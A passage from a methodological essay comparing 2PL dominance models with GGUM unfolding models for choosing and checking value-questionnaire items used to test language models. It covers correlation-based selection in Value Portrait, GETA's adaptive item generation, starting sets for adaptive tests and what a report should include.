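Keeping the old slope would be worse. Suppose the tester scores newcomers with the 2PL fitted to the original sample, using this item and "taxes should double" (a = 2). A typical language model at θ = 2 agrees that taxes should double and rejects keeping them where they are. A typical one at θ = 0 gives the opposite answers. The 2PL determines position from the weighted sum of agreements, which is 2 for the first model and 1.99 for the second, so they get practically the same position despite disagreeing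 about both statements.

This worry is realistic because existing samples are lopsided. In the survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, every language model was on the Democratic side.

Fitting a GGUM to a one-sided sample doesn't fully solve the problem. The two models' curves nearly coincide on one side of the peak, so the analyst would probably get an α near 2 and a very uncertain δ. The analyst can at least tell from that uncertainty that the data don't show where agreement peaks, whereas a fitted 2PL gives no sign of this.

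### Why α and a aren't comparable

An item's α from the GGUM can't be compared directly with its a from the 2PL, partly because of a difference in notation. Many versions of the 2PL multiply a by a constant, 1.702, to bring the curve close to a normal distribution's. Zhang includes this constant in the 2PL but not in the GGUM. An a of 1.18 in Zhang's notation has the same log-odds slope as an a of 2 in the notation used here.

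Discrimination and information also depend on the unit of θ. If a program stretches the θ scale by a factor of two, every a and α is halved and all information values fall to a quarter of their size. The rising item's peak would drop from 0.25 to about 0.06, even though the answers are the same.

There is a deeper difference too. In a 2PL, a alone sets the height of the information curve, and b only slides the curve along the scale. In the GGUM, the threshold τ matters as well as α. These three items all have α = 2:

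| Distance from the statement | τ = 0 | τ = −1 | τ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 1.04 |

For respondents two units away, the item with τ = −2 is the best of the three, and the item with τ = 0 is nearly useless. Ranking the items by α would not show this difference, because all three have the same α.

Information curves avoid these problems if both fits use the same units, because information always converts to a standard error for θ. The analyst can align the units using the extreme statements, which the two models describe almost identically, by finding one shift and one stretch of the scale that make both models' curves for those statements coincide. If no single shift and stretch works, the models differ in more than their units, and the comparison is only rough.

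Aligned curves still can't show which model is right, because each curve is correct only if its own model is. For the worked item at θ = 1, the 2PL fitted to the full sample gives information of 0 and the GGUM gives 1.23, from the same answers. Higher information isn't evidence that a model is right, so the analyst has to compare the models' fit first.

### Choosing benchmark questions by information

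Researchers already use 2PL information to choose questions for language models when the questions have right answers. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. When their method tests a new language model, it updates the estimated ability after each answer and picks the remaining question with the most information at that estimate, so stronger language models get harder questions.

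The method was tested on saved versions of six language models from different stages of training. Validity was measured by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for a rival method using the same number of questions. The results also varied much less from one stage of training to the next.

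Information depends on the square of the discrimination a, so the method almost never picks a question with low discrimination. This is sensible for benchmarks, because Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. If strong language models do no better than weak ones on a question, the question is probably flawed.

The same inference fails for value items, since an excellent moderate statement can produce a flat 2PL curve, as a bad statement can. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) similarly consider the assumption of a rising curve sensible in educational testing but possibly too restrictive in political science and marketing. Hofmann and colleagues' 2PL also requires the slope a to be positive, so a value item with a falling curve would get a slope near zero unless the tester reversed its coding first.

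Switching to GGUM information would help, but the rule of picking the most informative item at the current estimate would then skip the statement that best shows whether the language model is moderate. Testing usually starts with an estimate in the middle of the scale, and that statement, the worked item, has no information at exactly that point. Averaging the information over all positions that are still plausible would reduce this problem.

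### Why correlation rules drop moderate statements

Most questionnaire developers select items by simpler rules than Fisher information. Zhang lists the usual ones, including item-total correlations and factor analysis. By these rules, an item is good if it correlates strongly with the other items and loads on the same factor as most of them. Neutral items tend to fail both tests.

Factor analysis can also split a single unfolding scale into two factors. Davison made this argument in 1977, and Spector and Brannick (2010) discuss it in *If Thurstone Was Right, What Happens When We Factor Analyze Likert Scales?* A statement located at δ = 0 is related only to the second factor, distance from the middle, so a tester who keeps only the items on the main factor will discard it as off-topic.

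Testers also like to delete items to raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of items varies together:

alpha = N/(N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Ten yes-or-no items, each with a variance of 0.25 and correlations of 0.3 with the others, have an alpha of 0.81. Adding a peaked item that is uncorrelated with the rest lowers alpha to 0.78, so a tester who deletes items that lower alpha would delete this one.

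Some rejected moderate statements are bad items. Zhang reports that in two studies with carefully written intermediate items, slightly more than 60% of those items had the intended peak. A correlation near zero doesn't distinguish them from the items that failed.

Zhang suspected that some intermediate items failed because respondents didn't know how to read them. One typical item describes a person who has a daily organizer but struggles to keep it up to date. Psychometricians expect people to disagree if they are too disorganized to own one, and also if they own one and keep it perfectly, but respondents may find the item confusing. Zhang therefore gave some of 1,977 online workers a short training in how to interpret such items. When the answers were yes or no, more intermediate items worked in the trained groups, and those items were more discriminating and informative. The training didn't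 improve how well scores predicted other measures.

An item's discrimination thus depends partly on the instructions. A tester could easily put similar instructions in a language model's prompt, but I'd be careful with this. The explanation that people can disagree from above or from below may itself cause the model to produce the peak the tester is looking for.

### The correlation rule in Value Portrait

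Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, used a correlation rule to build a test of language models' values. Song and colleagues later used its queries and replies to represent ordinary use. The test has 26 queries from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query, making 520 items.

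Han and colleagues recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each reply on a six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in the PVQ-21, a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between each reply's ratings and the raters' scores on each value. A reply became an item for a value if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

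Checking items against people's actual values, as Han and colleagues did, is a real improvement on guessing which value an item expresses. Earlier benchmarks relied on human or machine annotators to make that judgment. Han and colleagues tested twenty items from each of two such benchmarks, and only one item from the first and two from the second correlated with the value on their label. They also asked GPT-4o to write 80 replies that each expressed a particular value, and only 9 correlated with the intended value.

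But the rule probably lets in many false positives. Of the 5,200 combinations of a reply and a value, 549 had significant correlations above 0.3 or below −0.3. With 46 raters, a little over 4% of the combinations, or about 220, would pass by chance even if no reply were related to any value. Some of the published examples look like noise. A bland reply that defines love as emotional connection, shared experience and dedication correlates at −0.38 with universalism and 0.33 with power. Advice to bring in a trusted adult has a larger correlation, 0.53 with conformity, and that one is easier to explain.

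Han and colleagues point out that when a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, the two are usually neighbors in Schwartz's theory. This is weaker support than it seems, because people's scores on neighboring values tend to rise and fall together. A reply that correlates with one value by chance will therefore often correlate with its neighbor too.

The rule also has false negatives, and here the shape of the curve matters. Suppose raters are spread evenly over the five positions from −2 to 2 and answer yes or no. The correlations would be:

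| Item | Correlation with position | Passes the 0.3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked, located at 0 | 0 | no |
| Peaked, located at 0.5 | 0.27 | no |
| Peaked, located at 1 | 0.51 | yes |
| Dips at 0 | 0 | no |
| Rising, a = 2, b = 3 | 0.22 | no |
| Rising, a = 1, b = 0 | 0.56 | yes |

The three peaked items have the worked item's α and τ. Such a rule therefore tends to discard replies that express roughly the average rater's position, and replies that appeal to raters at both ends but not in the middle, like "taxes should change from their current level". It can also discard steep items that separate only the most extreme respondents. Those items would be informative about respondents at the far end under a 2PL, so their loss comes from using correlations, not from unfolding. Six-point ratings are less noisy than yes-or-no answers and would raise the nonzero correlations, while errors in the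 PVQ-21 scores would lower them.

Moderate replies may have been rare to begin with, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for replies that were realistic "yet polarizing". Han and colleagues report correlations but no curves, so it is unknown how many of the rejected replies have peaked curves.

Some of the replies with strong correlations may have peaks too. In one query, a parent asks whether it was wrong to force a seven-year-old to finish a video game level. The reply calls teaching perseverance vital but warns against forcing the child. Its correlation with achievement is −0.32, so people who value achievement highly tended to find it less like their own thinking. People who care very little about achievement might also reject it, because they don't think perseverance is vital. The correlation is compatible with either a falling curve or an off-center peak.

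An off-center peak would matter when the respondents change from people to language models. For example, a reply that expresses fairly high benevolence and peaks at θ = 1 among people passes the rule easily, with a correlation of 0.51. Most of the 44 language models that Han and colleagues tested put benevolence among their top priorities. If that means they sit at 1, 2 and 3 on the human scale, benevolence and agreement would correlate at −0.62 among them, and counting agreement toward the benevolence score would penalize the most benevolent language models. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a reply that peaks at the human average would fail the rule but could separate these language models sharply.

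Han and colleagues found high internal consistency in the language models' ratings, with alphas from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. This is some evidence against widespread reversals, because items that ran in opposite directions would lower alpha. But language models differ in how readily they rate any reply as similar to their own thoughts. On the items for the five personality traits, one Mistral model's average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 2.4, while a DeepSeek model's ranged from 3.7 to 4.3. Differences like these make all the items rise and fall together and can produce a high alpha by themselves. Han and colleagues subtract each language model's average rating before comparing values. Correlating each item with the rest of its scale after the same subtraction would show whether any items are reversed among language models.

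## Choosing a set of value items and checking it

A tester choosing value items should start with how the answers will be scored. Some tests score each answer by whether it meets a norm, such as not helping someone commit a crime. A language model that is more careful about harm should meet that norm more often, so a dominance model is a reasonable starting point. Other items cover contested questions that no norm settles, such as how high taxes should be. For these, the tester has to check the shape of the response curves before using a dominance model to choose items.

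The shape of an item's response curve depends on the scoring rule as well as the topic. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the best reply names them and adds a warning. If the tester passes every reply that contains nothing harmful, the chance of passing only rises as a language model becomes more cautious. If the tester passes only replies that answer the question and include a warning, a model can fail by leaving out the warning or by refusing to answer, so the chance of passing peaks at moderate caution.

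### Generative evolving testing

The most developed method for choosing value items for language models is generative evolving testing of values (GETA), which uses a 2PL model. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Raising the Bar* and call the latent position "value conformity".

GETA builds on computerized adaptive testing, the approach that Hofmann and colleagues use to pick the most informative benchmark question after each answer. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses the same rule but stops at a preset threshold instead of after a fixed number of questions. Under a 2PL, the ideal next item has b equal to the current estimate and the highest possible a. Ordinary adaptive testing looks for such an item in a fixed pool, while GETA generates new ones:

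1. It fits a 2PL to language models' answers to existing items, using neural networks to estimate the parameters. It also trains a generator, based on Llama 3 8B, to write items with a requested difficulty and discrimination.
2. It estimates each language model's conformity from a few starting items, then requests new items with b close to that estimate and a high a.
3. The generator writes 100 items, all the language models answer them, and GETA estimates the items' actual parameters.
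4. The ten items closest to the request update the language model's estimate. Items that miss the request by a wide margin become training data for the generator.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for ten rounds.

In one published run, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to name the virtue or vice shown in short scenes. Its estimated conformity rose to 1.51 after a round that included an item with a difficulty of 0.74, so GETA gave it harder items, including one at 1.28. The estimate then fell to 1.41. After a round of easier items, including one at 1.01, it fell again to 0.81.

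Jiang and colleagues started from 15,000 items in 12 existing datasets, with 5,000 each on social bias, ethics and toxicity. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 2. To check validity, they correlated the resulting scores with public safety leaderboards, with unseen items of the same kind, and with items from different sources. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1. If they used the usual conversion, (r + 1)/2, a value of 0.5 means no correlation at all:

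| Version of the method | Overall validity | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Existing items instead of generated ones | 0.859 | 0.72 |
| Maximum likelihood instead of neural estimation | 0.488 | −0.02 |
| Both changes (ordinary adaptive testing) | 0.759 | 0.52 |

Generating new items added very little to GETA's validity, and on items from different sources the version without generation did slightly better. Most of GETA's advantage over ordinary adaptive testing came from how it estimates the parameters. The check also used only eight language models, and with so few, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.95.

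The scoring rules fit a dominance model, but the latent position, "value conformity", may be partly a readiness to refuse. Every bias item asks for a choice between two options, and either choice counts as biased, so a language model passes only by declining to choose. Refusals also count as conforming on two of the three kinds of ethics items, and they are unlikely to be toxic. A language model that refused everything would therefore pass most of the test.

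The results for Llama 2 illustrate this. The bias scores are scaled so that the lowest of the eight language models gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0 when Jiang and colleagues used the existing items directly, and 1 under GETA. They then found that 40% of its replies were biased, compared with 81% for the 70-billion-parameter version. They suggest that the larger version follows instructions too readily and so makes the choice that the prompt demands. The percentages support GETA's ranking of the smaller version as less biased, but the explanation suggests that obedience affects the score.

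Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one item response model and that another might measure conformity better. The choice of model would matter more for contested positions, because the 2PL also guides the generator. In a balanced sample, "taxes should stay about where they are" gets a 2PL slope near zero. GETA always requests a high slope, so its generator would tend not to produce statements like that one. A tester might then find that a dominance model fits the generated items well, without learning that the method tends to leave out items that don't fit.

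### Choosing peaked items adaptively

GETA sets an item's difficulty to the language model's estimated position. This rule fails completely for a peaked item, which gives no information about a respondent located exactly at the item's position. For items with the same α and τ as the worked item (2 and −1), information is highest when the statement is about 0.94 units above or below the respondent.

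McMillan (2019), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment*, explains why the first few questions are especially hard to choose. A person who strongly rejects a statement near the middle of the scale could be on either side of it. The program's best single estimate is therefore still in the middle, so the program may ask about the middle again.

McMillan's remedy is to present two or three statements from different parts of the scale before the test starts adapting. He tested it by simulating short adaptive tests from 1,724 online workers' answers to a pool of 111 conscientiousness items. The starting set was the most important feature of a successful adaptive test. Adaptive tests measured people's positions more accurately than fixed tests but were no better at sorting people above or below a cutoff. McMillan also cites work by Roberts, Lin and Laughlin in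 which seven or eight items from a pool of 20 were enough to measure attitudes to abortion.

A starting set can still fail to distinguish respondents at opposite extremes. Suppose it contains "taxes should fall a little" at δ = −1 and "taxes should rise a little" at δ = 1, both with the worked item's α and τ. A respondent at θ = 1 usually accepts the second and rejects the first, but respondents at θ = −3 and θ = 3 each reject both 88% of the time. Adding "taxes should double" (a = 2, b = 1) separates them, because a respondent at θ = 3 accepts it with probability 0.98 and one at θ = −3 almost never does.

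Averaging information over several positions doesn't solve the problem of sides. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) notes that Fisher information is an inaccurate guide to precision when a respondent has answered only a few items. One alternative is to calculate how much variance in the respondent's estimated position will remain, on average, after each possible next item. The table does this for a respondent who is equally likely to be at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 at the start. The rising item is "taxes should be higher than they are now" (a = 1, b = 0), and the peaked one is "taxes should stay about where they are":

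| What the tester has already asked or learned | Variance now | After the rising item | After the peaked item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| Answers to "taxes should be abolished" and "taxes should double" | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Answers to those two and one rising item | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| The respondent is at 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

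As a first question, the peaked item doesn't reduce the average variance. Agreement makes the middle more likely and disagreement makes both ends more likely, but the best single estimate is 0 either way. After a few other answers, the peaked item becomes about as useful as the rising one. Once the tester knows which side of 0 the model is on, the peaked item is much more useful. An intermediate item should therefore come after several items that show which side the model is on.

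Adaptive testing with unfolding models is still practical despite these difficulties. Su (2017), in *Investigating Constraint-Weighted Item Selection Procedures in Unfolding CAT*, found that Fisher information and two broader measures of information performed similarly, as did the GGUM and the 2PL. That is some reason to expect small differences when the pool of items is large and varied. But two item response models can measure positions equally precisely and still lead to different items, and a tester of values also cares which statements are in the questionnaire.

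### A selection procedure

For a fixed set of items, the tester can fit both models, put them on the same units, and rank the items by average information under each. The average should cover positions that the sample really includes. With language models spread evenly over the five positions from −2 to 2, and ignoring estimation error, four statements would come out like this:

| Statement | Average information, 2PL | Average information, GGUM | What to do |
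|---|---|---|---|
| "Taxes should double" | 0.38 | 0.38 | keep |
| "Taxes should be higher than they are now" | 0.17 | 0.17 | keep if the side is still unclear |
| "Taxes should stay about where they are" | 0.00 | 0.67 | inspect |
| "Taxes pay for public services" (everyone agrees) | 0.00 | 0.00 | drop |

Items that rank high under both models are the safest to keep, because keeping them doesn't depend on which model is chosen. Items that rank low under both can be dropped. The third statement ranks at the bottom under one model and at the top under the other, so neither ranking is enough to decide whether to keep it.

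The tester first checks the plot of raw answers, which should show several unrelated language models on each side of the apparent peak. The peak should also remain when the answer options are reordered. If language models at the two ends give opposite reasons for disagreeing with the item, it probably works as intended. If they object to an ambiguous word, the tester should rewrite the item.

An item can also look much better under the 2PL than under the GGUM. This is usually a sign that the GGUM fit failed, so the tester should refit the GGUM before dropping the item.

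Some changes in rank between the 2PL and the GGUM will be noise. Suppose an item has a true 2PL slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the tester knows the exact positions of 43 language models, which are normally distributed. The standard error of the estimated slope would still be about 0.4. Two such items could easily get estimates of 0.6 and 1.4, and the second would then seem to have more than five times as much information at its peak. To see how much noise changes the ranks, the tester can split the language models in half, fit the same item response model to each half, and compare the two rankings. Only rank changes between the 2PL and the GGUM that are clearly larger than the changes between the halves need an explanation based on the shape of the curve.

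The final set should contain extreme items from both ends, some rising items near the middle, and the intermediate items that passed inspection, preferably at several locations. Keeping more than two answer options also helps. In *The random-threshold generalized unfolding model and its application of computerized adaptive testing*, Wang, Liu and Wu (2013) simulated adaptive testing with another unfolding model and got more precise estimates with more options and longer tests.

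The last step is to repeat the whole selection, from the ranking to the final fit, with some language models left out. It is best to leave out a whole family at a time, as when predicting hidden answers. The tester can count how often each item is selected, then use the chosen items to estimate the positions of the family left out. These estimates should match those from the full questionnaire and, most importantly, put each language model on the same side of the scale. An item selected only when one family is included may distinguish that family from the rest for some reason other than its values.

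### How stable discrimination is

Ability tests give some sense of how much a selection can change. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 language models on arithmetic word problems in 11 languages and 103 on a general knowledge test in 7 languages. They used translations of the same questions, fitted separate item response models in each language, and compared the results.

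Under the 2PL, an item's difficulty in one language correlated with its difficulty in another at a little under 0.5 on average, while the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10. Estimation noise explains little of the low correlation for discrimination. When Dhar and colleagues randomly split the language models in half and fitted the arithmetic items within a single language, the discrimination estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.61. That implies a reliability of about 0.76 for estimates from all 102 language models, and correcting for it raises the cross-language correlation only to about 0.14. An item that separates language models sharply in English may therefore hardly separate them in Swahili, even when the arithmetic problem is the same.

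Choosing items by 2PL information, which depends heavily on discrimination, didn't work especially well. Dhar and colleagues used 80% of the language models to choose half of the items by their information at θ = 0, then checked whether accuracy on those items ranked the other 20% of models the same way as accuracy on the whole test. For arithmetic, the median rank correlation was 0.95, slightly below the 0.96 for random halves. For general knowledge, it was 0.83, compared with about 0.70 for random halves and 1.00 for items chosen with a simpler model that gives every item the same discrimination. A median of 1.00 is surprisingly high for half a test, so the size of the simpler model's advantage needs confirming.

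The selected items also depend on where on the scale the tester calculates information. In the arithmetic data, the best 125 of the 250 items at θ = −1 and the best 125 at θ = 1 had about 47 items in common, fewer than the 62 or so that two random halves would share. A 2PL should produce this low overlap. Hofmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a language model improving during training: the most informative items changed from very easy to very difficult. A tester who selects value items only at θ = 0 could similarly end up with a questionnaire that measures language models poorly at the ends of the scale.

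Uncertainty about the item parameters can also change which items are selected. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) ranks items by information in two ways, first treating the estimated parameters as exact and then averaging over their plausible values. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.28 for a language model at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 for one at the 75th, where items ranked higher by the first method tended to rank lower by the second. Averaging is safer for value items, especially because GGUM estimates of an extreme item's location δ are often very poor.

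These studies used questions with right answers, and Dhar and colleagues tested only open language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. There are reasons to expect value items to be less stable across languages, though they might be more stable. In the general knowledge test, difficulty was less consistent across languages for business, humanities, social science and other non-science questions than for science and medicine, and questions about values are usually more like the non-science questions. A value item can also peak at different positions in different languages, which would change its 2PL slope even if its GGUM discrimination stayed the same. A tester should therefore repeat the selection in each language rather than reuse a set chosen in English.

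### What to report

Readers can judge a set of value items only if they can see which choices affected it. A report should give:

- the exact wording of each statement and its answer options, with the languages and option orders used
- which answers count as agreement or as meeting the norm, and how the tester handled refusals
- every language model tested, with its version, family and any persona prompt, and how many fall on each side of each intermediate item
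- the fit of both item response models to the same answers, including predictions of hidden answers and any failure to converge
- each item's information under both models, and the positions used to calculate it
- the items whose selection depends on the model, how often they survived refitting, and why the tester kept or dropped them

The report should also include the rejected items and their answers, because a reader who sees only the items that passed a 2PL can't tell whether the others had peaks. For a method like GETA, it should include the generated items too. Different language models get different questions, so there is no single questionnaire to rerun, and readers can check the curves only from the published items and answers.
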